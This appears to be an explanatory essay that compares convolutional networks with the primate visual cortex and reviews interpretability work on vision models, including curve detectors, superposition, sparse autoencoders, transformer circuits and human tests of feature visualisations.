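# How Well Convolutional Networks Are Understood Compared with Biological Vision, and Whether That Matters for Safety-Critical Perception

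## What are a convolutional network and a visual cortex?

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label for it, such as "pedestrian" or "no tumour". It applies the same small filters at every position of the image, then applies further filters to the results, layer after layer. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in these filters, called weights. It adjusts them until the network's labels agree with the ones people gave to a large collection of example images. The visual cortex is the part of the mammalian brain that does much of the comparable work. In humans it is towards the back of the head. The design of convolutional networks goes back to experiments on the visual cortex of cats.

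Convolutional networks and the visual cortex are both good at recognising objects, and nobody can fully explain how either one does it. An engineer can inspect every weight in a network and still not know why it misread a particular photograph. Neuroscientists have less complete data, since they work from recordings of a small sample of cells. This is a practical problem as well as a scientific one, because convolutional networks and their descendants are used in cars, hospitals and aircraft, where a misread image can kill someone.

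### Convolution, worked by hand

A filter, or kernel, is a small square of weights with k rows and k columns. Lay it over a patch of the image, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it, and add up the products. That sum is one number in the output. Then slide the filter along by a pixel and do it again. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the formula:

$$\text{out}[x,y] = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \text{in}[x+i,\,y+j]\; w[i,j]$$

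Here in[x, y] is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), and w holds the weights. The lecture slides by Kira, in *Machine Learning Applications*, have a 3×3 example:

```
filter            patch of image
1   0  -1         200  150  150
2   0  -2         100   50  100
1   0  -1          25   25   10
```

The top row gives 200 − 150 = 50, the middle row 2×100 − 2×100 = 0, and the bottom row 25 − 10 = 15, for a total of 65. This filter subtracts the right column from the left, with the middle row counting double, so it measures how much brighter the left side is. A uniform patch scores 0. A clean vertical edge, with 200 all the way down the left column and 0 down the right, would score 800, so 65 indicates a faint edge at best. (Mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it and call the unflipped version cross-correlation. Since training finds the weights anyway, the distinction makes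 no practical difference.)

The 3×3 filter needs only nine weights because the network reuses them at every position in the image. A 1024×1024 image has about a million pixels, and Kira points out that a layer connecting every pixel to every output would need hundreds of millions of weights. That layer would also have to learn what a cat looks like separately for the bottom left and the top middle of the picture.

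A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a filter has a separate set of weights for each. A 3×3 filter therefore has 27 weights, plus a constant called the bias. A layer applies many filters to the same input. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map, which becomes one channel of the input to the next layer. Researchers who study what a network has learned usually treat each channel as one unit.

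Two simpler steps normally follow the convolution. The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With it, the filter above responds to edges that are bright on the left and outputs zero for edges that are bright on the right. The ReLU also makes stacking layers useful, because a stack of convolutions with nothing nonlinear between them would be equivalent to one big linear filter. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small block of the feature map. This shrinks the map and often lets an edge move by a pixel without changing the output.

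A unit's receptive field at a given position is the region of the image that can affect its value there. TheField grows with depth. A 5×5 filter reaches two pixels in each direction, and a second 5×5 layer on top reaches four. Pooling widens the field faster. Deep layers can therefore respond to large, complicated things such as a face, while the first layer can respond only to tiny patches. In a classifier, the last layers are usually fully connected and turn the final feature maps into one score per category.

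Training starts from random weights. The network processes some labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the right answers. Backpropagation, the chain rule of calculus applied backwards through the layers, then computes which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss. Repeating those nudges many times is called gradient descent. The tutorial *Convolutions for Images* trains a filter with only two weights. The image is a black stripe on white, and the desired output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns back to white, and 0 elsewhere. The filter [1, −1] produces this output exactly. Starting from random weights, ten rounds of gradient descent produce about [1.04, −0.93].

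In that toy case, we can check that training found the right filter because we knew the right filter beforehand. For a network with millions of weights, we have no known set of correct filters to compare against. The labels specify what the network should output but not how it should compute that output.

### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

In primates, the retina samples the scene finely at the centre of gaze and coarsely towards the edges, as *The importance of visual features in generic vs. specialized object recognition* notes. Its signals travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and then to the primary visual cortex, V1. The pathway for recognising objects, called the ventral stream, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT. According to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, neurons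 in V1 respond to short line segments at particular angles, and some at the far end of IT respond to whole objects or faces.

The chain works fast enough for humans and macaques to recognise an object they have seen for less than a tenth of a second, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. The responses in IT depend on which object is present and change little when its position, size, pose or background changes. This stability is the hard part of object recognition, because two pictures of the same dog can have almost no pixels in common.

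The best-known account of how the chain begins comes from experiments on cats. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cortical cells in anaesthetised animals while shining patterns of light on a screen. They had found an effective stimulus partly by luck. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that spots of light had failed to make the cortical cells fire until one day in 1958, when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus and a cell suddenly began firing rapidly. The slide's straight edge had excited the cell, not the dot.

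They classed 233 of the 303 cells as simple. A simple cell has regions where light excites it next to regions where light suppresses it, with straight boundaries between them. It responds best to a slit or edge of light at a particular place and angle, and turning the stimulus more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Hubel and Wiesel mapped the regions with small spots of light and could usually predict from the map how the cell would respond to other shapes. The edge filter above is a crude model of a simple cell.

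The other 70 cells were complex. These also responded best to a particular angle, but an edge or slit at that angle could excite them across a much wider area, and maps made with small spots did not predict their behaviour.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to account for both types. Cells in the thalamus have round receptive fields. If several of them with centres along a line feed one cortical cell, that cell will respond to a bar along the line. If several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions feed another cell, that cell will respond to a bar at that angle anywhere in the area they cover. They added that the proposals were tentative and "should not be interpreted literally."

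### From cat cortex to computer vision

Engineers still took the scheme fairly literally. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network from alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, modelled on simple and complex cells. All the S-cells in one plane had the same input weights, shifted from place to place, which amounts to convolution. Each C-cell responded strongly if at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood did, which is close to pooling. Fukushima then repeated the pair of layers several times, going well beyond what anyone had observed in the cortex. He knew that some evidence already contradicted the original hierarchy, such as direct connections from the thalamus to complex cells. His aim was partly scientific, because physiology alone seemed unlikely to reveal how brains recognise patterns and a working model might give a clue.

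The Neocognitron learned without labels. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept a similar architecture but trained it by backpropagation on labelled digits, most of them from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, because many connections shared weights. It misclassified 3.4% of the test digits, and the error rate fell to 1% when the 5.7% of digits with the least clear-cut scores were rejected. Bad segmentation and wrong labels accounted for about three quarters of the errors, and some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people. In a few cases, though, this small, early network was wrong "for no discernible reason."

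Convolutional networks became prominent in 2012, when an eight-layer one called AlexNet won a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The true category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and had learned from over a million labelled images. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, interprets this result as showing that the features neuroscientists had found could support vision, given suitable data and learning algorithms. She also notes that resemblance to biology has not been a driving concern in computer vision since then.

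The resemblance was always partial. The cortex has no obvious place to store a single copy of a filter for use at every position, so each patch of cortex presumably has to develop its own connections. These connections may well end up similar, since edges and textures look much the same everywhere in the visual field. Neurons also communicate in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, whereas a unit in a network outputs a number. Fukushima took that number to represent a firing rate, which discards any information in the timing of the spikes.

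The largest difference may be that signals in a standard convolutional network travel only one way, from image to answer. In the cortex, later areas also send connections back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area connect sideways to each other. Lindsay therefore treats standard networks as models of only the very first stages of visual processing. She advises researchers who compare them with animals to flash each picture briefly and follow it with a masking pattern, which prevents much of the later feedback and sideways signaling.

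### Four things "understanding" can mean

Claims that scientists do or do not understand a visual system often run together several achievements.

One is predicting how the system will respond to a new image. Lindsay describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers recorded from neurons in V4 and IT of macaques, fitted each neuron's responses as a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units, and tested the fit on images they had held back. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. Such predictions can be made without any insight into how either system works.

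Control goes further: it means choosing an input that produces a desired response. Researchers have used networks as stand-ins for neurons, synthesised images that should excite those neurons as much as possible, and shown the images to animals. According to Lindsay, the neurons fired above their normal rates, even though the images looked unnatural.

A description of the mechanism identifies the parts and what each computes from its inputs, as Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme does. Their scheme could be false even if it predicted every response correctly, because the cortex might produce the same responses through different connections. The equivalent in an artificial network is a circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers have traced a number of these circuits.

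Finally, someone may know the rule that formed the system. Le Cun and colleagues knew theirs completely because they had chosen the training images, the loss and how the weights were updated. Nobody can write down such a rule for a cat's cortex, which is the product of evolution, growth and experience.

It is possible to have some of these four without the others. The people who built the 1989 digit reader knew the rule and every weight, but could not say why it failed on certain digits. For safety, prediction is the most directly useful of the four, provided that it holds for the images the system will process in use. The usual argument for also wanting the mechanism is that a good record on past images may not carry over to new conditions, and knowing how the system works might reveal in advance where it will fail.

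### Safety-critical perception and the networks now in use

A function is safety-critical if its failure can cause death or serious injury. Detecting pedestrians for an automatic brake is a clear case. Medical imaging is less clear, because much depends on who acts on the output. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that models for imaging and diagnosis are now commonly used to advise clinicians, who remain responsible for the patient. In many other fields, safety engineering has a stricter standard, under which the manufacturer should demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe without a human to catch its mistakes.

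The models in these roles in 2026 are often no longer purely convolutional. Plain convolutional networks remain common in medical imaging and small embedded cameras, and many larger systems combine convolution with a transformer, but outsiders can't give an exact breakdown because manufacturers rarely publish full designs. An image transformer divides the picture into patches and updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others. This lets distant parts of a scene influence each other within a single layer, where a convolutional network would need many. The transformer computes the mixing weights from the content of each image, whereas a convolutional filter stays the same after training.

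In a typical hybrid, convolutional layers turn pixels into feature maps and a transformer relates those maps across the scene. Tesla presented such a system for driving at a public event in August 2021. A convolutional network processed the image from each camera, and a transformer merged the results into a single view from above. Much of the detailed research on what individual units compute concerns older image classifiers built from convolutions alone, so it applies more directly to the convolutional network in a system like Tesla's than to the transformer.

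## What has been worked out inside convolutional networks?

The most thorough attempt to explain how a convolutional network works internally is the Circuits project, which a group based mostly at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The group studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It has about 10,000 units and was trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the contest that AlexNet won.

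Most researchers who tried to explain networks wanted a simple account of a whole model's behaviour. The Circuits group instead spent thousands of hours on single units and the weights between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic building blocks of a network, and each corresponds to a direction in a layer.
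2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The group calls this universality.

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. If **a** is the list of the units' activations and **v** is a fixed list of weights, the feature's strength is **v** · **a**, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. In the simplest case, **v** has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the feature is one unit.

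### Curve detectors

The group's main example is a family of ten units in mixed3b, the last of the five InceptionV1 layers that the group calls early vision. Each unit responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. InceptionV1 was trained on labels such as dog breeds, and it developed curve detectors without being trained to find curves. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between the two, which made them a good test case.

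Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, four based on the units' behaviour and three on their weights. To test behaviour, they synthesised images to excite each unit as strongly as possible, and always got curves. Such images can mislead, so they also looked at photographs. Those that excited a unit most had curves at the expected orientation, and those that excited it moderately had flatter or tilted curves. The researchers then drew their own curves. The best of these pushed a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. Finally, they rotated photographs that excited one unit, and its response faded as the response of the unit for the next orientation grew.

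Researchers studied one unit, 3b:379, especially closely. A researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit, and the patches with high activations were overwhelmingly curves. But high activations are rare, since the unit outputs zero in about 89% of cases and most of its other outputs are weak. When cases are weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and when they traced what had activated the unit in patches labelled "unrelated", they found faint curves in many of them. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on using the network's internals to overrule the human labels, so 55% is the safer figure.

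The drawn curves also showed that barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted a unit's response by several standard deviations. It may therefore be correct to call the unit a curve detector even though it does not detect curves reliably.

### How the weights build a curve

The remaining three arguments come from the weights. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle. Units in the second layer combine Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark swapped, so the exact position of the edge matters less. This resembles the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells. These units are combined into detectors for lines and tiny curves in the third layer, early curve detectors in the fourth, and full curve detectors in mixed3b.

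In the last step for an arch-shaped curve, for example, a 5×5 grid of weights connects the early arch detector to the full one. The large positive weights lie along an arch-shaped path through the grid, with small negative or near-zero weights around them. Each short piece of arch that the early detector finds along that path adds to the full detector's total, so a long, clean arch adds to it along the whole path. The early detector for the opposite shape, a cup, has negative weights along the path, so a cup suppresses the full arch detector.

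The grid for a curve at another angle has the same pattern, rotated, which the group calls equivariance. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the project in the Alignment Newsletter and put the curve circuit at around 50,000 parameters. He estimated that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

The curve detectors' outputs also feed into units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer, as one would expect. The last and most demanding argument comes from rebuilding the detectors by hand. A researcher wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, using the group's explanation rather than copying the trained values. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that these artificial detectors' responses to synthetic curves approximated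 those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. However, Shah notes that the hand-written version, unlike the trained one, does not cope with varied colours and textures.

A working copy shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. The researchers had also derived the algorithm from InceptionV1's original weights, which supplies most of the missing evidence. The evidence is still incomplete because Olah and colleagues could not say what many of the smaller weights do, and because the 5×5 grids are products of two successive convolutions, calculated by ignoring the ReLU between them.

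### A feature nobody expected

In mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, the researchers found a family of fifteen units that they had not expected. This is the best evidence against the possibility that they recognised only the features they already had in mind. Curve detectors are weaker evidence because neuroscientists had already found neurons that respond to curves, so the researchers could easily have guessed that the network would contain them.

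*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or coarse texture (low spatial frequency) on the other. They typically respond to a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also respond to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, so they do not simply detect the edges of objects.

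These detectors are built mainly from two groups of units in the preceding layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse. In a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, the fine-texture units have positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the coarse-texture units have the reverse. All the detectors in the family use the same two groups, in different spatial arrangements. The network uses their output mainly to find boundaries. Of the twenty mixed3b units most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind, often regardless of which side is blurred.

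This family also provides some of the better evidence for universality. The researchers found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the residual network ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also checked the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found the same combination of a fine-texture part and a coarse-texture part. Olah and colleagues had less evidence for universality in 2020, and called it anecdotal.

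Researchers have since compared many more networks, usually at a coarser level. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review studies in which networks developed similar internal representations, in some cases down to individual units, despite having different starting weights, sizes, architectures and training sets. They also cite a 2026 result that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured. So some early features seem to recur widely, but it is much less certain whether whole circuits recur in later layers.

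### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes over a hundred kinds of dog, and many of InceptionV1's units are devoted to them. One circuit, spanning four layers, handles the direction a dog's head is facing. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. At the end, units that take positive input from both pathways respond to a dog's head facing either way.

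In units that respond to dogs in any pose, the weights depend on how the dog's parts are arranged. The units for a head with a neck, for instance, respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues had not expected anything so orderly, since a unit could detect dogs by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 tutorial, Olah reports that the network misclassified right-facing animals when researchers removed its unit for a right-facing head and neck. This is good evidence that the unit matters for those animals, but weaker evidence for the two-pathway account as a whole, because other connections run more directly from eyes, snouts and fur to the later head detectors. Nobody rebuilt this circuit by hand as they did the curve circuit.

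### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that no single description covers everything they respond to. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images synthesised to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, which is evidence against the unit detecting some subtle shape that all three share. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to interpret, because the weight between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 connections between meanings.

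A unit can respond to two different things even when an earlier layer has separated them. Layer mixed4c has a fairly pure car detector, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for storing a feature across many units that each help to store other features too. They think this lets the network represent more features than it has units.

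As a toy example, suppose a layer has four units and must record which of six objects is present. Four units form exactly six pairs, so each object can have its own pair, with both units outputting 1 when that object appears. A later unit can detect a car by adding the outputs of the car's two units, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. If only a car is present, this gives 2 − 1 = 1. The detector for any other object shares at most one unit with the car's pair, so it gives 0. The four units therefore store six features without error, and each is polysemantic because it belongs to three pairs.

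If two objects appear whose pairs of units do not overlap, all four units output 1 and the later layer detects all six objects. The scheme therefore works only if the objects rarely occur together. Real layers have hundreds of units, which allow for an enormous number of directions that barely interfere with one another, so errors this large should be rarer. Still, the example suggests how an unusual combination of objects could confuse a network that handles each of them well.

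### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many units, one remedy is to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Let x be the activations at one position in an image. The autoencoder computes a strength f for each feature and then tries to rebuild x:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

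Here d_i is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts w, c, b and d to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features at once, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. In the toy example, a car gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could represent this as "unit 1 plus unit 2", with a penalty of 2λ, or as a single car feature with the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), with a penalty of √2 λ (about 1.41λ). Both rebuild x perfectly, so the single car feature gives the lower total loss.

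In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the five early layers, using two to eight times as many features as units and five billion sampled activations. The ten original curve detectors had left gaps at certain orientations. The method found new curve detectors that filled several of those gaps and that nobody could have seen by inspecting one unit at a time. The Circuits group had also been unable to categorise a unit in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and Gabor-like filters.

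The result was less clear for a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each orientation, as hoped, but also one for both together. Gorton suspected an error and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the combined feature shrank and the two separate ones grew. This fits the idea that the combined feature was an artefact, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

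Most layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, but later experiments on mixed3b contradicted this. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder variant that limits how many features can be active at once, and nevertheless reports specialised 5×5 branches in all five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e.

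Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on image transformers as well, including CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The main doubt about the method, for these models as for InceptionV1, is that its features are not a unique decomposition of a layer, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different individual features, even when the features together span much the same space. A feature that is easy to interpret is therefore a candidate part of the mechanism and still needs the kind of testing that the curve detectors got.

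### How much of InceptionV1 has anyone explained?

Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in early vision. The five early layers have 1,056 units. If coverage means the share of units, about 850 of the 3,000 would be in early vision. The group would then have understood only around a quarter of the units in later layers, which deal with whole objects. "Quite well" was the group's own judgement, and it studied some units for months and others for a few minutes.

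The share of weights that anyone has explained is much smaller. InceptionV1 has several million, so the roughly 50,000 in the curve circuit are about 1%. Other circuits add to that, but nobody has rebuilt most of them from scratch. Olah wrote in his slides that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge. Sparse autoencoders must have improved coverage since then, but Gorton gives examples rather than a full count, so there is no newer percentage to compare with the 2020 estimate.

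Small networks are not necessarily easier to understand. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online series of papers and notes, that they failed to understand small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Le Cun and colleagues' 1989 network performed much the same task. Superposition is one suspected cause, and another is that small networks may lack crisp features.

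Researchers also cannot always find a feature that corresponds to a large model's ability. Shah describes a study of individual units in CLIP, one of which responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider". CLIP can also often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit and no sign of a combination such as "California" plus "city".

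### Circuits in vision transformers

Reading weights by eye, as the Circuits group did, takes months for one family of units. Other researchers automate part of the work by searching for the connections a network needs for a given task. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies this approach to AlexNet. The circuits for different categories ranged from nearly separate to almost entirely shared, with anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their connections in common.

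*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to connections in image transformers. The components are attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and small fully connected networks called MLP blocks. Each adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. To find the circuit for zebras, the researchers run the model on a photograph of a zebra and on a copy in which software has replaced the animal with plausible background. Then, one connection at a time, they replace the signal from the zebra photograph with the signal from the copy, and discard the connection if the zebra score hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit, which they call faithful if it performs the task almost as well as the full model.

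In a standard image transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's connections still recognized the target class with near-perfect accuracy. That accuracy was measured on images of the target class, so it doesn't by itself rule out that a zebra circuit would also label other animals as zebras. However, merging the circuits for two classes reportedly let the model distinguish between them.

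Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether circuits could be used to correct mistakes. Written words can mislead CLIP, which may classify an apple as an iPod if a label reading "iPod" is taped to it. The researchers found the circuits that carry this effect and suppressed the signal in them. With large text on the image, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the border, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

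These results are impressive, but a circuit here explains much less than the one for curves. It identifies which connections matter but not what the components they link compute, so nobody could use it to write a replacement by hand. It also isn't unique, since circuits found for the same class from different samples of images had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean identical sets of connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job.

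Hu and colleagues make a related point: when removing or altering a component changes behaviour, the component is relevant, but several accounts of its role may fit the same change. In their example, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the region, because the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Something similar happens in transformers, where later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head. The work on curve detectors does well by this standard because the researchers specified an operation and built it, but most of the other results do not yet meet it.

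Simon and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to this research, judge that it "remains largely a qualitative science" and relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. They also describe a split between an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic one that wants targeted interventions for particular problems. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update". The update notes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

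## Can images made to excite a unit show what it detects?

The Circuits group used activation maximisation to synthesise images that excite InceptionV1's units. These images are called feature visualisations. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published its best-known version in Distill in 2017. Other evidence supports the curve detectors, but many beliefs about what networks detect depend more heavily on feature visualisations, so it matters how reliable the visualisations are.

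### How the program makes the picture

Training adjusts a network's weights, whereas activation maximisation keeps them fixed and adjusts an image to increase a unit's activation. The method usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation calculates, for each pixel, how much brightening it would raise or lower the unit's activation. The method then changes all the pixels slightly in the directions that increase the activation and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps.

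On its own, this tends to produce a fine speckle that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the goal as:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr)$$

Here s(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight of R(x). *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through their sparse-autoencoder features, uses two penalties. One grows with the squared pixel values and discourages extreme values. The other, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and discourages speckle. *SALVE* also applies small random transformations to the image at each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit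 when transformed.

The choice of penalty affects the picture even in very simple cases. The 3×3 edge filter from the worked example of convolution subtracts the right column of a patch from the left. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), gradient steps turn the left column white and the right column black, for a score of 1,020. The middle column has zero weights, so it doesn't affect the score and keeps its starting noise. Adding a light penalty on squared pixel values turns the middle column black. Penalising squared differences between neighbouring pixels instead turns it mid-grey, making the picture a smooth ramp from white to black.

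A unit deep in a network has a receptive field of thousands of pixels, so the penalty can affect the result much more. Zhou and colleagues point out that a penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. The resulting image therefore reflects both that assumption and what the unit responds to.

### The claim about causes

The main argument for optimising an image, rather than searching ImageNet's more than a million photographs, is that features in photographs tend to occur together. If the photographs that excite a unit most all show dogs, the unit might be responding to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. If the optimised image contains only eyes, the unit is presumably responding to the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write, "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." On this view, everything in the image is there because it raised the activation.

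The edge filter is a counterexample to the literal version of the claim, since the penalty alone makes its middle column black or grey. A weaker version seems sound. If a pattern keeps appearing whatever the penalty and starting noise, it probably raises the activation. But that doesn't show how the unit responds to fainter or partial versions of the pattern, or whether a person looking at the picture can work out what raises the activation. Researchers can test the latter directly.

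### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether images made to excite a unit in InceptionV1 help people predict its responses. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that strongly excited it, so guessing would be right half the time.

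Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% when they were photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Scores were also not significantly higher for units that Olah and his co-authors had picked as especially easy to interpret.

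Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation is meant to describe how units behave on natural images. This is their reply to the possible objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. It is a good reply where safety is concerned, because a car's camera records real streets.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021) tested the claim about causes, which the previous experiment did not. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. Anyone who had learned from a visualisation what causes the unit to respond should have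 known which part of the photograph mattered.

The participants were 323 crowdworkers, plus the two lead researchers as experts. People who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, people who saw other kinds of example, such as photographs, were right 66–67% of the time, and people who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Seeing any examples made a statistically significant difference, but the kind of example did not. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63%. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. The test found no good evidence that synthetic images help more than other examples, but it used a square of fixed size, and a more precise test might find some advantage.

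*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines the utility of an explanation as how much more often people predict correctly with it than without it. The synthetic images had a utility of about 8 percentage points in the test with squares. Their utility was around 30 points in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, because people without examples were close to chance. The larger figure is a best case, since the researchers had made the task easy in order to find an upper limit.

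### Are larger or newer models easier to interpret?

There were reasons to hope so. A larger model has more units, so it might store fewer features in each. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. With photographs as examples, people scored roughly 80% on every model. None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were slightly harder to interpret.

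Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for all nine models. One of these was a version of the residual network ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Its synthetic images helped people considerably more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but less than photographs did.

The researchers then made the task a little harder for two of the models by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's range instead of the very extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. This is probably the most damaging result for practical uses of visualisation, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 in 100 photographs do, and most of what a deployed system processes will excite any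 given unit far less.

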